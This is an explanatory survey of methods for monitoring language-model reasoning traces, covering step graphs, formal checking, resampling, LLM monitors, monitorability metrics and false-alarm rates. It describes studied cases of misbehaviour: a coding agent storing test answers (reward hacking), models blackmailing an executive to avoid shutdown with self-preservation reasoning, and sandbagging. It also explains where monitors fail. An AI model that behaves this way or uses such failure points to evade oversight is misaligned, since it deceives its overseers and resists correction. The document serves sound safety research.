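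A backtrack edge connects a plan to the alternative that replaced it. Steps on the abandoned branch often have no path to the final answer. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the erroneous steps did not connect to a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into an incorrect one. A monitor that flags every erroneous step would therefore mostly flag work that the model had already discarded.

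The 79.6% figure is uncertain because a language model identified the errors, and when the researchers reviewed 153 of them by hand, 19.6% were not errors. A single missing edge can also make a mistake look unused by cutting its path to the answer, and an invented edge can have the opposite effect.

### Translating steps into a form that a program can check

A graph shows which premises a step uses, but not whether the step follows from them. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) tries to check this by having a language model translate the trace into a small formal language. Each translated step lists its premises by number and makes one claim. It may also update variables, such as a robot's position or a sum of money.

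| Step type | What the step does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | Brings in a premise from the problem | A language model judges whether it is consistent with the problem |
| Compute | Calculates a new value | A program, where the expression can be executed |
| Deduce | Draws an inference by a named rule | A language model judges whether the claim follows from the premises |
| Conclude | Gives the final answer | A language model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

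A program also checks that every premise a step cites comes from the problem or from an earlier step. After each step, it tests any constraint that can be written as a formula, such as a rule that a robot must stay out of a certain square. A language model judges the remaining constraints. If any check fails, the system rejects the trace and gives the model that wrote it a description of the error and up to five chances to repair the trace.

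Suppose that in a trace, Ana has $50, buys three books at $12 each, and has $16 left. The translation would be "money = money − 3 × 12", with a claimed new value of 16. The program calculates 14 and rejects the step.

This only works if the translation is accurate. The program checks the translated step, so a translation error can produce the wrong verdict on the original even when the arithmetic check works perfectly. If the translating model silently corrects the 16 to 14, the step passes, although the mistake is still in the original trace. If the original was right but the translating model copies the price as $13, the program rejects a correct step.

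Zhong and colleagues also worried that a translator might leave out a constraint to make a faulty trace look valid. They therefore have one model extract the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the trace, before another translates the trace. For the coding agent, the extraction should produce a requirement that the parser handle dates in general, which three stored answers would violate. But they also prompt the translating model to add any further assumptions the trace relies on. An assumption such as "only these three dates matter" could then enter the problem description, and later checks would treat it as given.

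To see whether poor translations caused wrong verdicts, the researchers had a language model rate the translations of 400 robot-planning attempts from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when VeryTrace's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. The difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings (standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.81), so it is weak evidence either way.

How much a program can check depends heavily on the subject. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 80.7% of the checks on compute steps were mechanical. On CLUTRR, a test about family relationships in short stories, the figure was 2.8%, and language models did nearly all the checking. Replacing the mechanical checks with a language model lowered the final accuracy on AIME from 90.0% to 83.3%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30.

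Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier separately on school mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones, which gives an error-detection precision of 89.5% and recall of 90.3%. These rates imply that about half of the solutions were faulty. If only one in 20 were faulty, the same error rates would lower precision to about 29%. The figures also cover whole solutions, so they don't show how often the verifier flagged the right step.

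Ordinary reasoning traces would probably be harder to translate than those in the main experiments, where the model was prompted to number its steps, list the premises of each, and break its work into the smallest possible pieces.

### Removing a sentence and resampling the rest

ReasoningFlow and VeryTrace work from the text of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues tested whether a sentence influenced the answer by removing it and letting the model continue.

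An older method, which the TRACES researchers also used, is to compare forced answers from just before and just after a sentence. By that measure, calculations matter most. But a plan can settle the answer long before the model is able to state it, and a forced answer misses this. Resampling avoids the problem because the model always finishes its reasoning:

1. Keep the trace up to and including sentence *S*, and let the model complete it 100 times.
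2. Go back to just before *S*, let the model write a new sentence *T* in its place, and complete the trace from there, again 100 times.
3. Discard the runs from step 2 in which *T* means much the same as *S*. An embedding model measures the similarity, and the cutoff is the median similarity between removed sentences and their replacements.
4. Compare the final answers of the remaining runs with those from step 1.

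The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

importance(*S*) = D_KL[ *p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ] = Σ *p*′(*a*) ln( *p*′(*a*) / *p*(*a*) )

Here *p*(*A*) is the distribution of answers with *S* in place, *p*′ is the distribution after *S* is replaced with something different in meaning, and the sum runs over all possible answers *a*.

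Take the coding agent's plan to return the expected values, with invented counts. With the plan in place, the agent again stores the answers in 90 of 100 runs. Without it, 40 of the 100 new sentences propose the same plan in other words, and 36 of those runs end in stored answers. The other 60 sentences say something different, and only 9 of those runs (15%) end in stored answers. The importance of the plan is

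0.15 × ln(0.15/0.90) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.10) ≈ 1.55.

Without step 3, the second distribution would be 45% stored answers and 55% repairs, and the result would be only 0.63, because the replacements that repeat the plan would reduce the measured effect by more than half. The KL divergence can handle questions with many possible answers, but unlike the simple difference in probabilities (0.75 here), it has no sign, so it doesn't show which answer the sentence makes more likely.

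The analysis covered 20 traces on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty had the most influence on the answer. Calculations, recalled facts and checks of earlier work had less. The ranking of the main categories held for a second model. Because the problems were chosen to have uncertain outcomes, the ranking may not carry over to easy tasks, where almost any continuation ends in the same answer.

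In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. Its expected accuracy fell over the next few sentences, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which began converting the number to decimal. The conversion led to the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

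This method takes a lot of compute. Analyzing an average trace of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 runs, with 100 from each position. If each run is on average half as long as the full trace, the analysis generates around 30 million tokens to study a trace of 4,208 tokens. Some estimates are still noisy, because fewer than ten replacements may differ in meaning from the original.

### Effects of one sentence on another

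The same runs can show whether one sentence makes a later one more likely. Bogdan and colleagues take the probability that a similar later sentence appears with the original sentence in place, then subtract the probability that it appears after the original is replaced. In the trace about the 488-page book, the wrong result of 89 raised the probability of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. That doubt in turn raised the probability of "Let me go through each step again" by 0.32. So the doubts affected what the model did next, even though the checks they prompted failed to find the error.

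Resampling captures both direct and indirect effects. To isolate the direct ones, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next, to one sentence and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial given the noise and the difference between direct and total effects. They also acknowledge that blocking part of a model's context puts it in conditions that did not occur in its training.

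They also looked for attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads focused mainly on plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling 512 of them cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, cut it to 37%. The heads appear to matter somewhat more than average, but showing this required disabling more than a quarter of the model's heads.

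### Where stated and causal dependence part ways

Lee and colleagues tested whether the attention-blocking scores could predict the edges in their graphs. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest ones before it. They conclude that causal dependencies do not reflect the structure of the text. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, since many of the automatically assigned edges are wrong and the blocking scores agree only loosely with resampling. But there are also good reasons to expect a mismatch.

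A step can support the answer in the text but have almost no effect on it. If a plan already determines which calculation comes next, removing the calculation changes little, because the model writes it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) gives an extreme case from a model that screened job applications. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

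The reverse also happens. In the base-16 problem, the wrong answer of 20 is not a premise for 19, and a text graph could classify it as an unused error. But blocking attention to the sentence questioning that answer affected the later sentences in which the model identified and explained the conflict.

An idea removed by resampling can come back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer returns, and recalculate its importance from the runs in which nothing similar appears again. They applied this method to four open models in a test scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. All the starting traces ended in blackmail.

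Some of these traces contained self-preservation sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, although a reader would naturally take them as the reason for the blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. This is partly a bias of the method, because a run in which no similar plan ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail. The same bias would also tend to raise the score for self-preservation, which makes the near-zero result more convincing.

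Self-preservation could still have played a part. The emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt when the sentence is removed, so the model could respond to the threat without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than definitive because their method cannot measure the model's internal representations.

The effect of a replacement also depends on where its wording comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the blackmail traces. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had almost no effect, and the model often ignored them or quickly moved on. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An experimenter who edited the coding agent's plan by hand could therefore wrongly conclude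 that the plan made no difference.

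## Language models as readers of reasoning

Resampling a single trace can take thousands of runs. Asking another language model what the trace means takes much less compute. The model can handle any wording, and the question can be about one step or the whole trace. But the answer is only a judgement about the text, so much of the research on these monitors tries to measure how often the judgement is right.

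### From trace to alert

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had language models look for errors in 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Three models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and eight monitors read them, ranging from the fairly small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. In the basic version, each monitor saw the problem and the complete solution. For an agent, the monitor could read the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or all of these.

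The rubric defines what the monitor looks for, which here was the earliest step that states something false. A false claim counted even if the model corrected it later, but trying an approach and dropping it did not count, and neither did leaving out a proof. In a pilot study, human annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, so the rubric had to cover that case explicitly. A rubric for the coding agent that stored three answers needs to be similarly explicit. A monitor can answer "Does the agent plan to return fixed outputs for the test's inputs?" much more consistently than "Did the agent cheat?", which leaves the monitor to decide what counts as cheating.

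Each monitor returned a yes-or-no verdict, the number of the first false step, a one-sentence reason, and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the solution contained an error. The confidence score lets the operator choose a threshold for flagging solutions. A threshold of 20 catches more errors than one of 80 but produces more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. It was 0.901 for Fable 5 and 0.473 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek result is slightly worse than guessing, so adjusting that model's threshold would have helped little.

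Another way to get a score is to ask the same question several times, which reduces the effect of random variation between replies. *AgentLTL* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro five times whether a trace of tool calls supported every factual claim in an agent's answer, and accepted the answer if most of the replies were yes. The judge agreed with an automatic check on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the check 20.9%, so the two would agree on about 75% by chance, and kappa was only 0.09. *AgentLTL* interprets the judge as stricter, with passing the check necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. The figures don't fit this interpretation well, because they imply that fewer than half of the answers the judge accepted had passed the check.

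A model can also use a rubric to grade traces. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a model rate traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They tested the rater by damaging good traces. Encoding the text lowered the legibility score, and deleting paragraphs lowered the coverage score. Five reasoning models scored between 95% and 99.9% of the maximum on hard problems they had solved. With scores this high, the method could detect a sharp decline in a future model, but it hardly separates the current ones. The grades also don't measure whether the reasoning is sound. A confused trace can be perfectly legible, and a trace in which the model admits to guessing a multiple-choice answer gets full marks for coverage.

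Finally, someone has to decide what happens after an alert. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the system could block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

### Single steps and whole traces

A monitor can read a finished trace, or it can judge each step as the model writes it. Only a monitor that works during the run can stop an agent before it acts. Yeadon and colleagues compared the two approaches. In the stepwise version, the monitor saw the solution up to the current step and decided whether that step introduced an error. It flagged the whole solution if it found an error at any step. The table shows averages over the eight monitors. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing scores 0.5.

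| | Whole trace | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

Stepwise judging did slightly worse on all three measures. Yeadon and colleagues suspect that monitors use the conclusion as a clue to whether the argument went wrong, and a stepwise monitor has to decide before seeing it. False alarms also accumulate across steps. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it has a 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5% chance of flagging a sound 12-step solution. This mostly hurts weaker monitors. When judging step by step, Fable 5 still cleared 96.7% of sound solutions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared only 17.8%.

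The amount of computation also grows quickly with the length of the trace, because the monitor needs the earlier text to understand each new step. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything so far after each sentence would process around 300,000 tokens. Reusing the stored computation for the earlier text avoids most of that work, but the monitor still has to give 144 verdicts. An operator could instead call the monitor only when the agent is about to do something hard to undo.

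### Why the reasoning may be worth reading

Korbak and colleagues begin their case for monitoring the chain of thought with how transformers, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, process text. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it again. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the written text at some point, which Korbak and colleagues call the necessity to think out loud.

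This shows that some of the model's reasoning appears in the text, but not that a reader can understand it. A model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't, because training on human writing strongly inclines them to use words as people do. The researchers also acknowledge that the relevant part of the reasoning might stay hidden while harmless parts appear.

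Models also tend to reason out loud when they don't need to. This propensity is useful to a monitor but gives weaker assurance, since a model could lose it without becoming less capable. The argument therefore depends on whether the monitored behaviour takes a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to do so, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. Storing three answers in a date parser takes almost no reasoning, so a monitor looking for that would rely on propensity.

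Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI (2025) obtained an early practical result by looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as evidence that monitors reading the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour more effectively than monitors reading only actions. This is often because a model that exploits a flaw in its task may write something like "Let's hack" before making an edit that may look like ordinary code.

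### Three ways to test a monitor

Melody Guan and co-authors built a broader set of tests for the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations of three types across 24 environments. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour.

| Type of evaluation | What the experimenters do | What the monitor has to find |
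|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and measure how the answers shift | Evidence that the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Choose problems with few valid solutions and have experts list them | The solution steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose tasks where a program or rule can label the output, for example as a reward hack | Signs of that property in the reasoning or actions |

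In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. More capable monitors did better, and giving a monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the chain of thought. The main exception was Scruples, where monitorability was very low. Scruples tests whether a model's reasoning shows that it is adapting its answer to please the user.

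Guan and co-authors also tried asking the monitored model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. This improved monitoring, especially when the model's original reasoning was short. Most of the gain came from the reasoning the model wrote before its reply, and monitors given only the reply improved less. The researchers call these results preliminary because they tried only a few forms of question.

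### What g-mean² measures

The main metric in these tests is g-mean², the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

For the monitor of 1,000 coding traces in the earlier example, g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.968, or about 0.77. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its TNR is zero, and a monitor that flags nothing also scores zero. The next table shows g-mean² calculated from the rates that Yeadon and colleagues report for whole solutions.

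| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.63 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash would rank first by recall, although it flagged 94.5% of all solutions. Its g-mean² is far below Qwen3-32B's, but their balanced accuracy is almost the same, and neither distinguished faulty solutions from sound ones much better than chance. A monitor that flags at random with probability *p* has a g-mean² of *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. A g-mean² score therefore means little unless it is well above 0.25, and a low score can result from a badly chosen threshold rather than an inability to read the trace.

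The name can also cause confusion because some papers report the square root, g-mean. A g-mean of 0.8 is the same result as a g-mean² of 0.64. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of the evaluations on 12 models, reports g-mean for outcome-property tests but only the true positive rate for process tests. The true positive rate alone doesn't penalise a monitor for reporting steps that aren't there.

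Each of these scores also depends on both the model that wrote the trace and the model that read it. The monitors in the table read the same 237 solutions (Fable 5 gave no valid verdict on three), and their scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.70. OpenAI treats monitorability as depending on both models, which fits these results better than the view in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) that it is an intrinsic property of the evaluated model, independent of the monitor.

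### Scoring a hint that only sometimes works

Intervention tests need an adjustment because they can't show which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with one. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the hint must have caused at least 0.60/0.80 = 75% of the B answers in runs that included it. The model might have given the rest anyway.

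The monitor shouldn't have to flag those other runs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the share of hinted B answers that the monitor flags by the minimum share caused by the hint, and capping the score at 1. With that minimum at 75%, a monitor that flags 60% of the hinted B answers scores 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. A monitor that flags 75% or more scores 1, even if it flags the wrong runs.

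This makes weak hints a problem. If the hint raises the share of B answers only from 20% to 22%, the minimum share is 0.02/0.22, or about 9%, so a monitor that flags one run in ten gets a perfect score. A hint with no effect can cause the opposite error. Random variation will make it look slightly effective about half the time, and a monitor that correctly finds no use of the hint will then appear to have missed it.

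In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets, with code for calculating g-mean² and a new way to filter out such cases. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain why it isn't enough to keep the hints with large measured effects. Some of those effects are large by luck, and calculating the score from the same runs carries the luck into the result. They therefore split the runs:

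1. Run each problem 30 times with the change to the prompt and 30 times without it.
2. Put 18 runs from each group in a selection set and 12 in a scoring set.
3. Keep the problem only if its effect in the selection set is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
4. Calculate the score from the scoring set, provided the effect there is also positive.

If 3 of the 18 unhinted runs choose B, at least 9 of the 18 hinted runs must choose B for the problem to be kept. With 8, the effect is 0.278, which is below the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.287. With 9, the effect is 0.333 and the threshold is 0.288.

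The new filter overturned an apparent finding that monitorability fell late in a training run on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and ordinary wrong answers were being counted as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. With the filter, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified after about step 600, below the minimum for reporting a result.

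Other researchers have used the released tests. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare its own model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, and finds that the two score about the same on the process tasks. The filter makes such comparisons harder on the intervention tests. A hint that sways one model may not sway another, so two models can be scored on different subsets of the same questions.

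### When the labels are wrong

Process and outcome-property tests can both mislabel what a model did. In a process test, a model may find a valid solution that the experts didn't list, and a monitor that describes it accurately still loses marks. Outcome-property tests depend on a rule for labelling the output. For example, the released set includes impossible coding tasks, where passing the tests is supposed to show that the model cheated. If a task is meant to be impossible because the program must be shorter than a reference solution by some margin, a model might still find an honest program that fits the limit. The rule would then label the model a cheat and count the monitor's correct report of no cheating as a miss. If the limit is obviously absurd, the model may treat it as a typo and openly change it, and people could disagree about whether that is cheating.

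Yeadon and colleagues criticise the more common practice of giving the monitor the correct answer. Having the answer raised the monitors' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. But the gain came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning, recall fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

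Yeadon and colleagues tested this directly by giving monitors the same solutions but changing the answer presented as correct. When seven of the monitors were given a faulty solution's own wrong answer, their flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. Even the strongest monitors were affected, with Fable 5's rate falling from 83.3% with no answer to 19.2% with the wrong one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had found the exact first error unaided, it passed the solution when given the wrong answer.

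Supplying a wrong answer also made the monitors flag sound solutions more often, raising the rate by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor identified a step in the middle of the reasoning as the error instead of reporting that the conclusion disagreed with the supplied answer. A monitor's stated reason for a flag can therefore be a rationalisation, so a reviewer has to check it against the trace.

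When a monitor is given an answer that its operator calls correct, it can reasonably trust that answer, so its score reflects both how well it checks an argument and how well it compares two answers. It has no answer key when an agent works on a new problem. Answer keys also contain mistakes: of 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective. Even careful labels are uncertain. The human annotations and a separate set produced by two language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3% of cases. Where both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, so locating 26% of errors exactly is not as poor a result as it sounds.

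### How much a trace can tell any monitor

A monitor can fail because of its own errors or because the trace lacks the information it needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes mathematically in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They use four variables: the prompt *X*, the chain of thought *Z*, the output *O*, and the property *Y* that the monitor should predict. *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output. For the coding agent, *Y* could be whether the finished code stores the test's answers.

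The conditional mutual information *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output, for a reader who already knows the prompt. It is zero if the output is equally likely to be anything whatever the chain of thought says, beyond what the prompt already implies. It splits into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

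The first term on the right is information about the property of interest, and the other is information about the rest of the output. Neither can be negative, so if the total is zero, the chain of thought contains no information about *Y* either. Anwar and colleagues also show that the gain in accuracy δ from reading the chain of thought, compared with reading only the prompt, has a limit even for a perfect monitor:

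0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

If *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms), reading the chain of thought can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it is zero, reading the chain of thought cannot raise accuracy at all.

But a positive total isn't enough. If a coding agent's reasoning discusses only what to name the function, it helps predict the code, but not whether the code will work on other dates. The information also may not reflect what caused the output. Anwar and colleagues note that a justification written after the model has effectively settled on its answer still contributes to the total, as does a chain of thought that simply includes part of the answer.

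Because δ is based on accuracy, it misses some of what a monitor could contribute. Suppose 10% of agents store the answers. A fifth of the traces look suspicious, and 30% of the agents that produced them store the answers, compared with 5% of the other agents. The most accurate prediction for every trace is still "no", so δ is zero. But a reviewer who read only the suspicious traces would find 60% of the agents that store the answers. The framework also leaves out anything that never affects the output, such as a bad intention that the model doesn't act on, although Korbak and colleagues consider spotting early signs of such goals one of the benefits of reading the chain of thought.

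An ideal monitor would know exactly how likely the model is to produce each possible output after a given prompt and chain of thought. It would also know which outputs have the property, and it would combine the two:

*m*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = Σ π(*o* | *X*, *Z*) · *g*(*Y* | *X*, *o*),

where π gives the model's true probabilities, *g* gives the correct label for an output, and the sum runs over all outputs *o*. A real monitor has to approximate both. Anwar and colleagues call the error in its picture of the model the information gap, and the error in its labelling the elicitation error. If the coding agent writes "handle it the same way as last time" and the monitor can't tell what code will follow, that is an information gap. If the monitor expects three stored answers but doesn't regard them as a problem, that is an elicitation error, and a better rubric might fix it.

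Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be larger than the information gap for current models. Using a copy of the monitored model as the monitor removes the information gap by definition, if the copy uses its own probabilities to predict the output. But it doesn't reduce the elicitation error, and a copy that doesn't treat stored answers as a problem in its own work may not flag them as a problem in a trace.

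### Rare events and false alarms

The effect of rarity on precision can become severe when a monitor judges single steps. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is of concern, and that a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 steps:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of concern | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless steps | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

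The monitor raises 1,089 flags, and 90 of them are right. The precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%. In general, with prevalence *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *r b* / (*r b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

This monitor's g-mean² is 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, higher than any in the table above. The score does not reflect the problem because neither rate depends on how common the behaviour is.

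Catching every step of concern would raise the monitor's precision only to 9%, while cutting its false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. False positives also accumulate over a whole trace. If the errors are independent, a harmless trace of 144 steps has a 76% chance of at least one false flag, so the monitor would flag most of the traces it read.

Having a second monitor check the flagged steps can raise precision considerably. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 81 real cases and 10 false ones remain from the 1,089 flagged steps, and precision rises to 89%. But two language models are likely to misjudge the same passages. If the second monitor repeats half of the false flags, precision is only 14%. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a monitor that reads text and a probe on the model's activations, may help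 more.

How much precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. At five minutes each, a person would need about 90 hours to review 1,089 flags. If the system instead has the agent retry the step, a false alarm uses a little computing time, and Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with a high false positive rate can be useful in that case.

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' trajectories over five months, according to the trade publication IT Brief Australia. None of the real conversations triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which went to safety and security staff for review, and many of those came from deliberate internal tests. A false positive rate of 1% would have produced at least 100,000 alerts, so the rate at that severity must have been far lower. Recall is harder to judge. The monitor flagged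 every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this comparison can't reveal cases that both missed.

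## Turning steps into vectors and grouping them

A rubric or a list of labels limits a monitor to what someone thought to look for. Another approach is to turn each step into a vector, then have a program compare the vectors or sort them into groups. Steps of a kind that nobody had listed could then form their own group. It is hard to know what the steps in a group have in common, because two steps can get similar vectors if they mean the same thing, use the same words, or come at the same point in a trace.

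### Comparing the text of two steps

Embedding models give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

where **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

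The simplest embedding just counts words, with one coordinate for each word. Suppose the coding agent could write any of these sentences about its date parser:

| | Sentence | Cosine similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The parser will work on other dates." | 1 |
| B | "The parser will not work on other dates." | 7/√(7 × 8) ≈ 0.94 |
| C | "This function also converts dates outside the test." | 2/√(7 × 8) ≈ 0.27 |

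B contradicts A but contains all seven of its words, while C says nearly the same as A and shares only "the" and "dates".

A trained embedding model can learn that "parser" and "function" may refer to the same thing, which would bring C closer to A but wouldn't necessarily move B away. For example, an embedding might have three coordinates, two for the topic and one for whether the parser works. If A is (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and B is (0.9, 0.4, −0.2), their similarity is still 0.92. In general, if a share *s* of a vector's squared length records whether the claim is affirmed or denied, and everything else stays the same, reversing the claim gives a similarity of 1 − 2*s*. A and B would be at right angles only if this one distinction took up half of the squared length.

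A monitor that searches for steps close to "I'll return fixed answers" could therefore also retrieve "I won't return fixed answers", much as a keyword search would. The same problem could affect the resampling experiments in *Thought Anchors*, which use an embedding model to discard replacement sentences that resemble the original. The experiments might discard a replacement that reverses the plan in nearly the same words as a repetition, although such replacements are the most informative.

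Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, used an embedding model to compare each reasoning step with the final conclusion. They sampled traces from two reasoning models, 64 for each of 60 competition problems, and started a new step at every "Alternatively". The first step was the most similar to the conclusion, and similarity declined over the later steps. They took this as a sign that the first step has the most influence. Similarity alone is weak evidence of influence, because the first step and the conclusion could resemble each other just by restating the problem.

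Their intervention is better evidence. They took a correct conclusion, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. In another version, they changed the remaining mentions of the correct answer by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an accuracy of 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one, and Qwen3-8B had 71.4% and 37.0%. The two versions differ only in a number, so their embeddings would probably be nearly identical.

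### Following the reasoning model's own activations

An embedding model that processes one step at a time gives "so that works" the same vector wherever it appears. The reasoning model's activations also depend on the earlier text, so they could differ when "that" refers to a different plan, but reading them requires access to the model's internals.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRE*, represent each step by the last-layer activation at its last token. A trace then becomes a sequence of vectors, **h**₁ to **h**_T. They want to detect when a model is going round in circles, so that a program can stop it. For each pair of neighbouring steps, they combine the distance between the vectors with the change in direction:

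z_t = ‖**h**_{t+1} − **h**_t‖ × (1 − cos(**h**_t, **h**_{t+1})).

If two steps are 10 units apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.2, z is 8. If they are 4 units apart with a similarity of 0.9, it is 0.4. The program looks for a repeating pattern in these values:

1. Take the most recent 32 values of z.
2. Compare the series with a copy of itself shifted by one step, then by two, and so on up to eight, using the Pearson correlation.
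3. Keep the shift with the highest correlation.
4. If the correlation is at least 0.7 and the shift stays the same for several steps in a row (eight worked best), conclude that the model is in a loop.
5. End the reasoning and ask for the final answer.

The idea came from plots of 70 traces. In one plot, z changed sharply where the model wrote "Alternatively, if I had used polar form", and rose and fell regularly where the model kept repeating a binomial expansion.

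The table shows the results for three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with the savings calculated from the reported token counts.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 90.8% → 92.1%, saving 28% of tokens | 85.0% → 88.3%, saving 33% | 50.0% → 50.0%, saving 14% |
| 14B | 92.3% → 90.8%, saving 30% | 86.5% → 87.3%, saving 21% | 50.0% → 53.3%, saving 15% |
| 32B | 95.8% → 96.5%, saving 21% | 87.1% → 90.6%, saving 36% | 60.0% → 70.0%, saving 25% |

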